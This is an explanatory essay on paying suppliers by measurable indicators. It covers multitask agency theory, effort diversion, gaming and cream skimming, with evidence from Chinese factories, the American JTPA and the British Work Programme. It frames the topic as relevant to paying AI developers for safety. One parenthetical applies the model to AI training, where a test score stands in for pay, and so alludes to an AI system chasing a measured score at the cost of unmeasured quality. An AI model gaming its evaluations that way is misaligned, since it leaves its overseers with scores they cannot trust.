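# Paying suppliers by measurable indicators when the buyer wants quality that cannot be measured

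## Why paying for an indicator can lower quality

Under outcome-based payment, a buyer pays for a measured result rather than for the supplier's hours, inputs or costs. Governments buy job placements and vaccinations this way, and firms pay salespeople commissions. The measured result is seldom all that the buyer wants. When it stands in for something nobody can measure well, the supplier has reason to produce the measured result and neglect the rest. Economists have studied for several decades when this leaves the buyer worse off than a fixed fee would. The question matters to anyone who wants to pay an AI developer for safety, because much of what makes an AI system safe is hard to put into a payment rule.

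Suppose a homeowner (the buyer) hires a builder (the supplier) to renovate her kitchen. She wants it finished by the first of June. She also wants the builder to take care, which includes laying the tiles straight, returning her calls, and warning her before she orders a sink that will not fit. The finishing date is contractible, meaning that both sides can measure it and prove it to a third party, so a court or an arbiter could enforce payment based on it. Care is the unmeasured quality in this contract. She will notice some of it at once and some only after years of use, and she could prove very little of it to a judge, so she cannot write it into a payment rule. Now suppose she adds a bonus of $200 for each day the builder finishes early. The number of days saved becomes the indicator (or proxy), the measured quantity on which payment depends. The $200 is the incentive strength, the amount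 by which the supplier's pay changes when the indicator changes by one unit.

Clauses that tie a builder's pay to the completion date are rare in home renovation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, treated that as a puzzle, since delays are common and badly disrupt the household, and commercial builders often sign such clauses. They explain that an office block is a more standardised product, so a commercial buyer can specify and check its quality, and then safely pay for speed. A homeowner cannot, and a builder who hurries for the bonus saves time by taking less care. They also allow that homeowners may change their plans too often during the work for a date clause to hold.

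### The case for paying by results

Advocates of outcome-based payment argue that paying by the hour rewards suppliers for working more hours. Under a cost-plus contract, in which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a margin, a supplier that finds a cheaper method reduces its own income, and the buyer has to check timesheets and invoices to learn whether the spending was necessary. If the buyer pays for the result instead, the supplier keeps what it saves. It also chooses the method, which makes sense when it knows the trade better than the buyer. If the method fails, the supplier bears the loss, which matters especially when the buyer is spending public money.

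A good deal of economic theory supports paying suppliers for results. Holmström (2016) explains the simplest case, a supplier with one task and no aversion to risk, in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. The buyer gets the best possible outcome by in effect renting the business to the supplier, who pays a fixed sum and keeps the full value of what it produces. Nobody has to monitor the supplier, because it weighs its effort against the full value of that effort.

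Results depend partly on luck, and a risk-averse supplier wants compensation for bearing that risk. In Holmström's version of the one-task model, the best share of each extra dollar of value to pay out is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the supplier's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement, and c″ is how quickly the cost of further effort rises. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the buyer should pay out half. Advocates count the transfer of risk as a gain, but in this formula it is a cost. It is a gain only where the supplier can control or absorb the risk at lower cost than the buyer can.

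Even so, the share in that formula is always above zero, which implies that some payment by results is better than none, however noisy the measurement and however risk-averse the supplier. This conflicts with the fact that most employees earn fixed pay, including many whose output their employers could measure well.

People who worked with indicators noticed the problem long before theorists explained it. The management scholar Steven Kerr described it in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. The same year, the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Later in the decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more an institution bases its decisions on a quantitative social indicator, the more it encourages people to corrupt the indicator and distort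 the process behind it. These are good warnings, but a buyer cannot use them to predict when the damage will occur or how large it will be.

### Two tasks, one of them paid

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the supplier has more than one task. Their main example is a teacher, who chooses how much effort to put into drilling the basic skills that a standardised test covers and how much to put into curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the test does not cover. These efforts together have a private cost to the teacher, C, and a benefit to the employer, B. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of whatever it can measure. To do as well as possible, the teacher raises each kind of effort until one more unit would add as much to C as it adds to pay.

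What follows depends on how the efforts interact in the cost. If an extra hour of drilling makes an hour on essays more burdensome, because the teacher has only so much time and attention, the two efforts are substitutes. A higher rate for test results then pulls effort out of essays. This is effort diversion: moving work from unmeasured quality to the indicator because only the indicator earns money. If drilling makes essays easier to teach, on the other hand, the efforts are complements, and paying for one encourages the other as well. (Researchers have since carried the model over to the training of AI systems, where a test score takes the place of pay.)

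The argument that a bonus can lower quality depends on people doing some work without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so a teacher on a flat salary will still teach some higher-order thinking. Older models assumed that nobody works without a reward. If that were true, a fixed fee would buy nothing, and there would be no unpaid quality for a bonus to displace. Anyone who thinks a particular supplier cares only about money should therefore expect less from a fixed fee than the model predicts.

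Their starkest result assumes that the home builder minds only how much total attention he gives the job, not how he divides it between care and speed, and that a job done with no care is worthless to the homeowner. Under a fixed fee, he willingly works up to the point where further effort becomes a burden, and he can follow the homeowner's wishes about how to split his time. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, he puts all his attention into speed, because an hour spent on care takes the same effort and earns nothing. The job is then worthless. A penalty for speed also fails, because he then gives speed no attention at all. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no incentive component, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

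The proof relies on the builder being perfectly indifferent between tasks, and few people are. A gentler cost function produces the same effect by degrees. Let a supplier choose measured effort e₁ and unmeasured effort e₂. The buyer pays b for each unit of e₁. The supplier also gets an intrinsic reward worth 1 from each unit of e₂, say from pride in the work. Its cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + 0.5·e₁·e₂, and the last term makes the efforts compete. The supplier sets the marginal reward of each effort equal to its marginal cost:

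b = e₁ + 0.5·e₂

1 = e₂ + 0.5·e₁

Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (b − 0.5)/0.75 and e₂ = (1 − 0.5b)/0.75, for any b between 0.5 and 2. Suppose the buyer's value is e₁ + 3e₂, so a unit of quality is worth three units of the indicator.

| Rate b | Indicator e₁ | Quality e₂ | Buyer's value | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2 |
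| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

As the indicator rises from 0 to 2, the value of the work falls by a third and the bonus bill rises from 0 to 4. A buyer who looked only at the indicator might well raise the rate again. At rates below 0.5 the supplier does no measured work, so a fixed fee also yields a value of 3, the highest in the table. At rates above 2 there is no quality left to lose, so value rises again with the indicator, but each extra unit costs the supplier more than twice what it is worth to the buyer.

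The general condition is easy to read off. When a higher rate draws out one more unit of e₁, the supplier cuts e₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂. Here C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ how fast the marginal cost of quality rises by itself. In the example the ratio is 0.5. Write B₁ for what the buyer gains from a unit of the measured task and B₂ for what it gains from a unit of quality. Raising the rate lowers value whenever

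B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ > B₁

which in the example reads 3 × 0.5 > 1. Had a unit of quality been worth less than 2, the bonus would have paid off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula for the best rate sets this comparison against noise and risk:

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The denominator is always positive, so noise and risk aversion can shrink the rate towards zero but cannot change its sign. The buyer should pay for the indicator only if the rate is positive. If the numerator is negative, the buyer should not reward e₁, even if they could measure it without error.

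The harm disappears when effort on one task does not make the other harder. If the term 0.5·e₁·e₂ is removed from the cost, the supplier delivers one unit of quality at every rate, and raising b from 0.5 to 2 lifts value from 3.5 to 5. If the term is negative, so that each effort makes the other easier, the same increase in the rate lifts value from 6.3 to 11.3. The indicator is the same in all these cases, so a buyer who wants to know whether an indicator is safe to pay for has to find out what else the supplier does with its time.

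The buyer therefore has remedies other than a lower rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the tasks can be divided between workers, the buyer should give the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. An employer can also forbid distractions, which in their account explains part of what people dislike about bureaucracies. A third remedy is for the supplier to own the asset that the neglected task maintains. A fast-food franchisee owns the long-run value of the outlet, pays at most 10% of sales in royalties and keeps the remainder, so they have a reason to look after it. The manager of an almost identical company-owned outlet typically gets a salary with no explicit incentive on sales or profit, because a strong bonus on this month's sales would draw attention away from work whose results appear next year.

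The buyer can also look for a supplier who cares about quality itself. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences favour whatever the firm measures badly, because the firm can then pay strongly for what it measures well. In the example above, a supplier with an intrinsic reward of 2 instead of 1 would still supply 1.33 units of quality at a rate of 2, and the buyer's value would be 5.3 instead of 2. Raising the rate further would lower that value, because the condition for harm does not depend on how much the supplier cares, but the value would start from a much higher level. It is hard to tell such suppliers from those who only claim to care.

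### How far the indicator points away from value

Besides creating competition for effort, paying for an indicator can cause losses by rewarding the wrong actions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to characterise a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise already discussed, and its distortion, which is the mismatch between what raises the indicator and what raises value. Distortion can be expressed geometrically.

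In the running example, one unit of the first effort adds 1 to the buyer's value and one unit of the second adds 3. These two amounts define the value arrow, (1, 3). One unit of the first effort raises the indicator by 1, and the second effort doesn't affect it, so the indicator's arrow is (1, 0). The angle between the two arrows, about 72 degrees here, measures the distortion. A supplier who works only to raise the indicator does exactly what the buyer wants if the angle is zero, and produces nothing of value if it is ninety degrees.

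With independent quadratic costs, ½e₁² + ½e₂², and no intrinsic reward, a supplier paid for value itself would choose e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 3. That would produce value of 10 at a cost of 5, for a surplus of 5. If the buyer can pay only on the indicator, at rate b, the supplier chooses e₁ = b and e₂ = 0, and the surplus is b − ½b². The best rate, b = 1, yields 0.5, so the best linear contract captures 10% of the attainable surplus. In general, with costs of this form and ignoring risk, this share equals the squared cosine of the angle between the value and indicator arrows, which here is 1²/(10 × 1).

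A cruder measurement can do much better. Suppose an inspector gives a rough overall score that responds equally to both efforts, so its arrow is (1, 1). The squared cosine is then 16/(10 × 2), and the best contract captures 80%. The score may well be noisier than the exact count, and a risk-averse supplier would charge for that, but the increase from 10% to 80% leaves plenty of room to pay the charge. Buyers and suppliers are often drawn instead to precise measures that are poorly aligned with value. Holmström remarks that employees tend to like accounting measures they can control, such as costs, and that these are often partial and so poorly aligned with true value.

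This calculation differs from the earlier table. When costs are independent and the supplier has no intrinsic reward, a fixed fee buys nothing, so paying by a distorted indicator cannot leave the buyer worse off than a fixed fee would, unless the buyer sets the rate too high. The buyer still misses most of the possible gains. Otherwise, payment destroys value only if the paid effort displaces quality that the supplier would have provided unpaid.

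In Holmström's version, the second effort is manipulation, which raises the indicator as much as real work does but is worth nothing to the buyer. The angle between what the indicator rewards and what the buyer values is 45 degrees. With the same quadratic costs, the best contract pays a rate of one half and produces half of the maximum surplus. At a rate of 1, the supplier does the right amount of real work but wastes so much effort on manipulation that the surplus is zero.

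This second kind of effort is usually called gaming. It raises the indicator through timing, relabelling, misreporting or designing for the test, without the improvement the indicator should show. The mildest form is timing. A salesperson who can't reach this month's target, or has already reached it, holds sales back to get a head start on next month's. Holmström points out that a constant rate per sale removes this temptation, because every sale earns the same amount. This is a good argument against bonuses that depend on reaching a threshold.

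The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer and measured their performance daily. As the goals became harder to meet, some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. According to figures Holmström cites, the bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. The scandal also damaged its reputation.

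Suppliers can also improve an indicator through selection, which means choosing easy cases and neglecting hard ones, as some job placement firms have done with the unemployed. Where a contract rewards an improvement, they can tamper with the baseline, the level from which the buyer measures the improvement. Some producers of greenhouse gas credits did this by first making more of the gas. Much then depends on the verifier (whoever measures the indicator or checks the supplier's report of it) and on who pays the verifier.

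Holmström encountered this problem before he developed a theory of it, when he was a 23-year-old planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He toured the company's factories to collect data for a model that would guide investment, and the people he asked wanted to know which numbers to give him to get money for their own factory.

### Contractors who keep what they save

A fixed fee is often a safe way to pay employees, because they do not keep the money saved by doing the job badly. But a contractor on a fixed price keeps every dollar it does not spend as profit, so the fixed price is itself a strong incentive to cut costs, even if quality suffers.

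Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a theory on this in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main application. A government can run a prison itself or hire a private firm to run it at an agreed price. Whoever runs it can look for ways to lower costs, some of which harm quality, and ways to improve quality. No contract can specify either in advance. A private contractor can adopt a cheaper method without permission and keep the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. Suppose the firm replaces experienced guards with cheaper recruits and saves $1 million a year, but violence rises by an amount that the government would have paid $1.5 million to prevent. The firm gains $1 million and the public loses $1.5 million, a net loss of $500,000, even though the firm has complied with its contract.

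To earn anything from improving the service, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price with the government, so it gets only part of the gain and invests too little in finding improvements. A public manager needs approval for both savings and improvements, and the government can replace him, so he keeps even less of the benefit than the contractor does. He therefore searches too little for either, but he has no reason to save money by wrecking the service.

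Contracting out works better than public provision when cost cutting does little harm to quality, as in refuse collection, or when the buyer badly needs new ideas. Public provision works better when cost cutting would severely harm quality and there is little room for innovation, as in maximum-security prisons.

The result also suggests an advantage of cost-plus contracts. They reward spending, as the advocates complain, but a supplier whose costs the buyer reimburses gains nothing by skimping. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole which finds that concern for quality is one reason buyers still use these contracts.

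### Promises that no court enforces

Buyers can often recognize quality that they cannot prove. The homeowner knows by the second week whether her builder is careful. If she expected to renovate a kitchen every year, she could promise him a bonus at her discretion and another job next spring if he did good work, and they would not need an indicator. Economists call this a relational contract, and both sides keep to it because they value the future business.

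In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy worked out the limits of promising a bonus for quality that cannot be measured. Once the supplier has done good work, the buyer saves money by denying that it was good, so she will keep her promise only if the bonus is smaller than what she would lose by breaking it. Suppose she owes a bonus of 10, and the relationship is worth 2 a year more to her than the arrangement she would fall back on if the supplier stopped trusting her. At an interest rate of 10%, that advantage is worth 20 today, so she pays the bonus.

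Suppose a better indicator lets a formal contract serve the buyer nearly as well as the relationship does, so that the relationship's advantage shrinks to 0.5 a year, worth 5 today. The buyer would now profit from breaking a promise to pay 10. The supplier can work this out, so he stops relying on the promise. The better indicator has ended an arrangement that worked, and what replaces it may be worse. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy proved that this can happen. They also found cases in which an indicator helps. In these cases, neither a formal contract nor a promise would work alone, but a combination does, because paying partly on the indicator leaves less for the buyer to gain by breaking the promise.

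Gibbons (2001) applied this line of work to supply relationships in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. *Performance Measure Congruity* extends the 1994 model to jobs with several tasks and again finds that subjective rewards are not always credible. Repeated dealing works only if the buyer comes back, learns about quality soon enough to act on it, and is free to favour a supplier that did well. A homeowner with one kitchen does not meet the first condition, and a public agency that must open each new contract to all bidders on equal terms largely fails to meet the third.

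### A test in five Chinese factories

Effort diversion is hard to test because the researcher has to observe quality that the employer cannot. In most earlier studies, workers knew that someone could observe the unrewarded part of their job, and they often expected to keep the job, so they had reason to maintain quality however they were paid. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by secretly hiring inspectors.

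The researchers ran nine sessions between April 2009 and July 2012 with 126 workers at five manufacturers in southern Fujian, China. The factories made clocks, alarm devices and GPS units, and the workers did simple tasks such as packing products or wedging components into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output, but they sampled at most 5% of the goods for defects and kept no record of who had made a faulty one, so workers risked almost nothing by being careless. The hidden inspectors checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

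Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline period of three to eight hours, half of the workers, chosen at random, received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. Then the groups swapped. The targets averaged 24% above baseline output, which an average worker could reach with effort. The bonuses were substantial. In one session, workers who earned 60 to 65 yuan a day received an average bonus of 25 yuan.

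Output per hour rose by 25.6% over the baseline under the bonus and by 9.4% under the encouraging letter alone, so the effect of the money was 16.2 percentage points. But quality fell. The average defect rate, as a share of all the defects a worker could have made, was 0.9% in the baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In regressions that compare each worker with herself at other times, the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% over the letter.

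That last percentage is an unreliable guide to the size of the effect. The regressions use logarithms, which are undefined for zero, and about a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every observation. They report that the size of the constant makes no difference to their results and that the plain defect rate gives qualitatively the same picture. Still, the raw average defect rates are a better guide to magnitude. These differ by 0.4 percentage points between the letter and the bonus, with a p-value of 0.06.

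The effect came almost entirely from workers who were normally paid a flat hourly wage. Among them, the bonus raised output by 29.0% compared with the letter, and the defect rate rose by 97.0%. Among workers at factories that normally paid a piece rate, output rose by 3.7%, with no statistically significant increase in defects. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also centres on this contrast.

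The researchers attribute this to piece-rate workers already producing close to their limit, which left little for another incentive to change. This is plausible, but workers were not randomly assigned to a type of pay. Base pay depended on the factory, and the factories gave their workers different tasks. Piece rates may also still harm quality, even though there was no further decline. In the researchers' model, a worker on a piece rate has already given up some quality before the experiment begins, and an experiment that adds a bonus would not detect that loss.

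Other evidence suggests that visibility matters as much as pay. Hong and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did no detectable harm to quality on tasks where managers could observe it. They also cite a study in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. In experiments in Kenya and India, teachers responded to performance pay with no measured decline in the outcomes it did not reward. And in a study of windscreen fitters on piece rates, the firm made each worker replace a badly fitted windscreen at his own cost, so his pay also depended on quality.

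In the Chinese factories, output net of defects rose under the bonus in every specification, even though the bonus diverted effort from quality. Whether the factories gained value overall depends on what a defect costs. For every 100 units made under the letter, workers on the bonus made about 116. On a task with one possible defect per unit, the average rates imply about 1.9 faulty units instead of 1.2. Before counting the bonus itself, which was roughly 40% of base pay, the scheme would have lowered value only if each additional faulty unit cost the buyer as much as about 25 extra units were worth. A wall clock that stops does far less harm than that, but an alarm that fails to sound during a break-in could do that much.

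## Job placement firms paid for each person put into work

Each worker in the Chinese factories handled the same product all day, but a job placement firm's clients differ, and some would find a job without any help. In the multitask model the supplier divides its effort between tasks, but a placement firm also divides its effort between clients. If it earns a fee for each client in work, it can raise its income through selection, by favouring the clients who need the least help. Economists and auditors have studied this closely in two large public programmes, one American and one British.

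### What the two programmes paid for

Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982 to fund training for poor and unemployed people. Courty, Heinrich and colleagues describe it as widely known for bringing outcome-based standards to American public training. Local training centres chose their trainees from eligible applicants, then reported how many had jobs when they left and what wages they earned. A centre that beat its standards received an award on top of its ordinary budget. Congress originally reserved 6% of the main training grant for awards and technical help. Each state wrote its own formula for distributing the awards, so there was no single national payment for placing a trainee in a job.

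The British government went much further with the Work Programme, which took in about two million people between June 2011 and March 2017 and cost around £2.9 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions sent long-term unemployed people to 18 contractors, who had two years to find them work and could choose almost any method. The Department paid the contractors a small fee for each person who joined, but phased this out by 2014. The rest of their pay depended on results. They received a job payment once a client had worked for 13 or 26 weeks, then a further payment for every four weeks the client stayed in work.

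The rates depended mainly on the client's age and benefit. Jobseeker's Allowance (JSA) goes to unemployed people looking for work. Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) goes to people whose illness or disability limits the work they can do, and it replaced an older payment called Incapacity Benefit. These are the rates for five of the nine original groups:

| Client group | Joining fee, first year | Job payment (maximum) | Weeks in work needed | Each further four weeks | Maximum without joining fee |
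|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSA, aged 18 to 24 | £400 | £1,200 | 26 | £170, up to 13 times | £3,410 |
| JSA, aged 25 and over | £400 | £1,200 | 26 | £215, up to 13 times | £3,995 |
| ESA, volunteers | £400 | £1,000 | 13 | £115, up to 20 times | £3,300 |
| ESA, new claimants | £600 | £1,200 | 13 | £235, up to 20 times | £5,900 |
| ESA, previously on Incapacity Benefit | £600 | £3,500 | 13 | £370, up to 26 times | £13,120 |

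For a jobseeker aged 25 or over, 70% of the maximum payment depended on the jobseeker keeping the job after the first six months. A contractor therefore had little reason to push people into jobs they would lose in a few weeks.

### Two clients and one fee

Suppose a firm earns £4,000 for each client who finds lasting work. One client, Anna, has recent experience and would probably find a job by herself. Another, Ben, has been ill for years.

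| Client | Chance of a job without help | Chance with help | Cost of helping | Extra fees from helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 70% | £300 | £400 |
| Ben | 10% | 25% | £800 | £600 |

If the firm has one place and can choose who fills it, it takes Anna. She brings in £2,800 on average and costs £300, for a profit of £2,500. The most the firm can make from Ben is £400, by enrolling him and doing nothing. The firm would still choose Anna if help made no difference to her, because it would collect £2,400 on average from jobs she would have found anyway. Economists call this form of selection cream skimming.

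If the firm has to accept both, it helps Anna, because the £400 in extra fees is more than the £300 cost, but it doesn't help Ben, because that would lose £200. Officials in the British programme call leaving someone like Ben without help "parking". If a job for Ben is worth £8,000 to the public, including the savings on his benefits, the firm is passing up help that would cost £800 and produce £1,200 of value.

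The government also pays far more for each extra job than the contract's fee per job. It expects to pay £3,200 for 0.8 jobs (0.7 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben), but the firm has caused only 0.1 of them, so each extra job costs £32,000.

Selection does not always waste money. If help raised Anna's chances by 15 percentage points and Ben's by 10, a government trying to maximise extra jobs would want the firm to favour Anna. The damage depends on whether the people with the highest placement rates also gain least from the service, which can only be determined by comparing them with similar people who did not receive it.

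### The indicator and the long run in the JTPA

Researchers ran a randomised trial of the JTPA, in which eligible applicants were admitted to the programme or turned away by lot. The difference in the two groups' later earnings measures the programme's impact. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) drew on this evidence in *The Performance of Performance Standards* and found that the short-run measures used to set the awards were only weakly related to long-run impact, and sometimes negatively, so a centre could score well while doing little to raise its participants' later earnings.

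Heckman, Heinrich and Smith explain in a working paper that the programme used such measures anyway because following people for years is expensive and managers would wait too long to learn whether they were succeeding. So the programme counted outcomes on the day people left or within a few months, and did not estimate what they would have achieved without it. This is an especially awkward way to judge training, because a trainee who goes on from a short course to college counts as a failure on the day she leaves, even if her earnings double five years later.

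The best reply to critics of these schemes comes from the same research. Heckman and colleagues found that centres responded to the standards, but that cream skimming (choosing the clients with the best job prospects) produced only small gains or losses in efficiency. This could happen if a client's prospects barely predict how much she will gain from training, because a centre that cream skims would then have about as much impact per dollar as one that picks clients at random. People turned away because of cream skimming still lose their chance of training, though, and a government that set up the programme for disadvantaged people may care about that more than about the average gain.

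Centres could also improve their figures without changing whom they trained. A trainee officially left when the centre closed her file, and the centre had some choice over when to do that. A centre might need 60% of its leavers to be in work to earn an award. By June it has closed 90 files, and 56 of those trainees (62%) have jobs. Ten more trainees have finished their courses but have no job. If the centre closes their files now, its rate falls to 56% and it loses the award, so it keeps them open until the new year begins in July. If only 45 of the 90 had found work, the award would already be out of reach, and the centre would do better to close all ten files at once to keep them out of next year's rate. Holmström's salesperson faces the same temptation near a monthly target.

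Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that timing exits in this way took time and money away from useful work and harmed the organisation's true goal.

Courty and Marschke also devised a way to detect gaming that nobody can see directly. *A General Test of Gaming* compares how closely a measure tracks an organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count for rewards. If the relation weakens, staff are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public agency were consistent with gaming, and the comparison is close to a direct test of Goodhart's remark. The problem may also grow with time. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, the closing chapter of a 2011 book on the American programmes, warns that staff learn the weak points of each measure from daily experience,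 so designers should expect to keep revising the rules.

### What happened to the harder cases in Britain

British contractors could not choose whom to enrol, as the American centres could, because the Department assigned people at random among the two or three contractors in each area, and participation was compulsory for most groups. Contractors could still decide how much help to give each person.

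The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reviewed the results after three years. Among jobseekers aged 25 and over who had completed their two years, 27% had achieved a job outcome. The Department had expected 39%, and the contractors had promised 42% in their bids. For those aged 18 to 24, the rate was 32%, against a minimum level of 44%. New ESA claimants did worst, at 11%, half of what the Department had expected. The scheme was still doing about as well as its predecessors. A short-lived earlier programme had placed 26% of comparable older jobseekers, and one for people on sickness benefits had placed about 12%.

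Contractors had meanwhile cut their planned spending on the harder cases. In the 20 contracts that the National Audit Office examined, they had planned to spend £1,360 on each new ESA claimant when they bid, but later reduced this to £630, compared with £870 for the main group of jobseekers. The people with the greatest difficulties were therefore due to receive less help than those closer to work, although reducing parking was one of the programme's four stated aims.

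The most a contractor could expect to earn from an average client, leaving aside the joining fee, was the maximum fee multiplied by the success rate. This helps to explain the cut.

| | JSA, aged 25 and over | ESA, new claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fee | £3,995 | £5,900 |
| Success rate the Department expected | 39% | 22% |
| Most a contractor could expect per client | £1,558 | £1,298 |
| Success rate of completed groups | 27% | 11% |
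| Most a contractor could expect per client | £1,079 | £649 |

Even on the Department's own forecasts, an ESA claimant was worth less to a contractor than a jobseeker. At the rates contractors achieved, the higher fee would have had to be about £9,800 to make them worth the same. A firm that calculated like the one in the example would ignore these averages and consider only how much its help raised a client's chances. Actual contractors seem to have based their budgets on the income from each group, and they complained to the auditors that an ESA claimant brought in less than a jobseeker.

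Parking did not account for all of the cut. Some contractors said that group sessions and less frequent contact suited people who were further from work. The Department could not easily check this because it had let contractors write their own minimum service standards. The contractors wrote 212 standards between them, and only four of the 18 set different standards for different groups. In one monthly check of case files, 46% of participants appeared to have had no contact with their contractor for two months, but the sample included people who had already left the programme, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of neglect.

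Paying by results partly protected the taxpayer. Up to March 2014, contractors produced 29% fewer job outcomes than the Department expected, and it paid them 19% less, £1.4 billion instead of £1.7 billion. The joining fees did not fall with the number of job outcomes, so the cost of each outcome rose from a planned £4,074 to £4,650. The Department expected the programme to save about £41 million, or 2%, over its life, compared with what earlier schemes would have cost for similar performance.

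The claims were also hard to check. For job payments, the Department tested a sample of each contractor's claims and cut that contractor's total bill by the share that failed, which saved £21 million. It had left this power out of the clauses on the four-weekly payments, and estimated that it lost £11 million as a result. Tax records suggested that contractors had also failed to claim fees for about 26,000 people who had held jobs long enough to qualify.

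The Department's worst mistake was the way it calculated bonuses for exceptional performance, which could overpay firms without misconduct by anyone. It divided the year's job outcomes by the year's new referrals, but most of the people who reached six months in work that year had joined the programme in previous years. If 1,000 people join every year and 250 reach six months in work, the rate is 25%. If only 700 join the next year and 250 of the earlier clients reach the mark, the rate rises to 36%, though the firms have done no better. Referrals did fall, so all 40 contracts were likely to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, at a cost of £31 million. The Department estimated that the bonuses would have cost £6 million under an accurate measure.

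### Higher fees for harder groups

In the example, the government could induce the firm to help Ben by raising the fee for placing him to £6,000. Helping him would then cost the firm £800 and raise its expected fee by £900. The government's expected payment for Ben would rise by £1,100, from £400 to £1,500. His chance of getting a job would rise by 15 percentage points, which is worth £1,200 to the government at £8,000 per job, so it would gain £100 overall.

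Suppliers respond to differential pricing as a government would hope. Courty, Kim and Marschke studied American training agencies whose performance rules made some groups more valuable to enrol than others. When a group became more valuable, agencies enrolled more of its members, and the additional people were weaker candidates than those already coming in.

However, the government has to set the price for a group that it can define and check. It can do this with benefit type, but benefit type is a poor guide to how hard a person is to place. Suppose Ben's group also contains Carla, who has a 50% chance of finding work unaided, and Dev, whose chance would rise from 2% to 10% if the firm spent £800 on him. At £6,000 a job, the firm collects £3,000 on average for Carla without helping her. Spending the £800 on Dev would bring in an extra £480 on average, so the firm doesn't help him. The higher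 fee makes Ben worth helping, but the firm now has the same reasons to select people within the group that it used to have to select between groups.

The payment group for new ESA claimants at first included only people whom the Department judged likely to be fit for work within six months. In November 2012 it began to refer people with a 12-month prognosis as well. It forecast that 16% of the remaining clients with the shorter prognosis would find lasting work, compared with 7% of those with the longer one. At a maximum fee of £5,900, a client with the shorter prognosis was therefore worth up to £944 on average to a contractor, and one with the longer prognosis up to £413. The Department later split the group by prognosis. But a medical forecast doesn't capture every barrier to work, and the National Audit Office points out that barriers such as substance abuse occur among claimants of every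 benefit type. Several contractors told the auditors that they ignored the payment groups when deciding whom to help, because the groups did not reflect individuals' needs.

The Department could have drawn finer groups by using work history, health and education to predict each person's chances of finding work. This would narrow the differences within each group, but it would also give contractors more to gain from having a client classified as difficult, and it would rely on facts that are harder to prove than which benefit someone receives. Even benefit type may be open to manipulation. *The Work Programme* (Kay and Marlow, 2020), the later official evaluation, found that people eligible for the programme spent more time than a comparison group on benefits other than those for jobseekers. It mentions, as an untested hypothesis, that a change of benefit could move a client into a group with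 higher fees.

### Jobs and extra jobs

Nobody published an estimate of the Work Programme's impact while it was running, because it had started everywhere at once and left no untreated group for comparison. After referrals ended, Kay and Marlow could compare about 20,000 jobseekers aged 25 and over who had become eligible in the last three months of referrals with a similar number who would have become eligible in the next three months. Over two years, the earlier group spent an average of 17 more days in work and 26 fewer days on out-of-work benefits.

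Only 38% of that group had joined the programme. If the whole difference came from them, joining added 46 days in work and cut time on benefits by 70 days. Allowing for changes in the labour market from one quarter to the next gives a range of 30 to 63 extra days in work. Each £1 spent returned an estimated £1.50 to the Exchequer within two years, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01.

These are good results for an employment programme, and they are evidence against the view that contractors collected fees for jobs that people would have found anyway. But they cover the main group of jobseekers in the programme's final months, when unemployment was low, and Kay and Marlow warn against extending them to earlier years. No comparable estimate exists for ESA claimants, who were most at risk of parking. The comparison was also with ordinary job centre support, so it shows that the service helped but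 not whether a fixed fee would have bought the same service. The best evidence on that is the auditors' comparison with earlier schemes, which relied less on payment by results and did about as well at slightly higher cost.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that performance contracts for social services raise measured performance, though often with distortions. They also report that some governments have gone back to fixed payments or taken the work in-house.

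An alternative is to pay for impact. Barnow and Smith describe the ideal as a system that rewards both a programme's effect on earnings and service to people who are hard to serve. Suppose the government sets aside a random comparison group of people like Anna and Ben and pays the firm £6,000 for each job its clients find above the number this group finds. The firm now earns £600 by spending £300 on Anna and £900 by spending £800 on Ben, so it helps both. The government does not need to know which client is which, and it pays £1,500 for a quarter of an extra job, compared with £3,200 for a tenth of one before.

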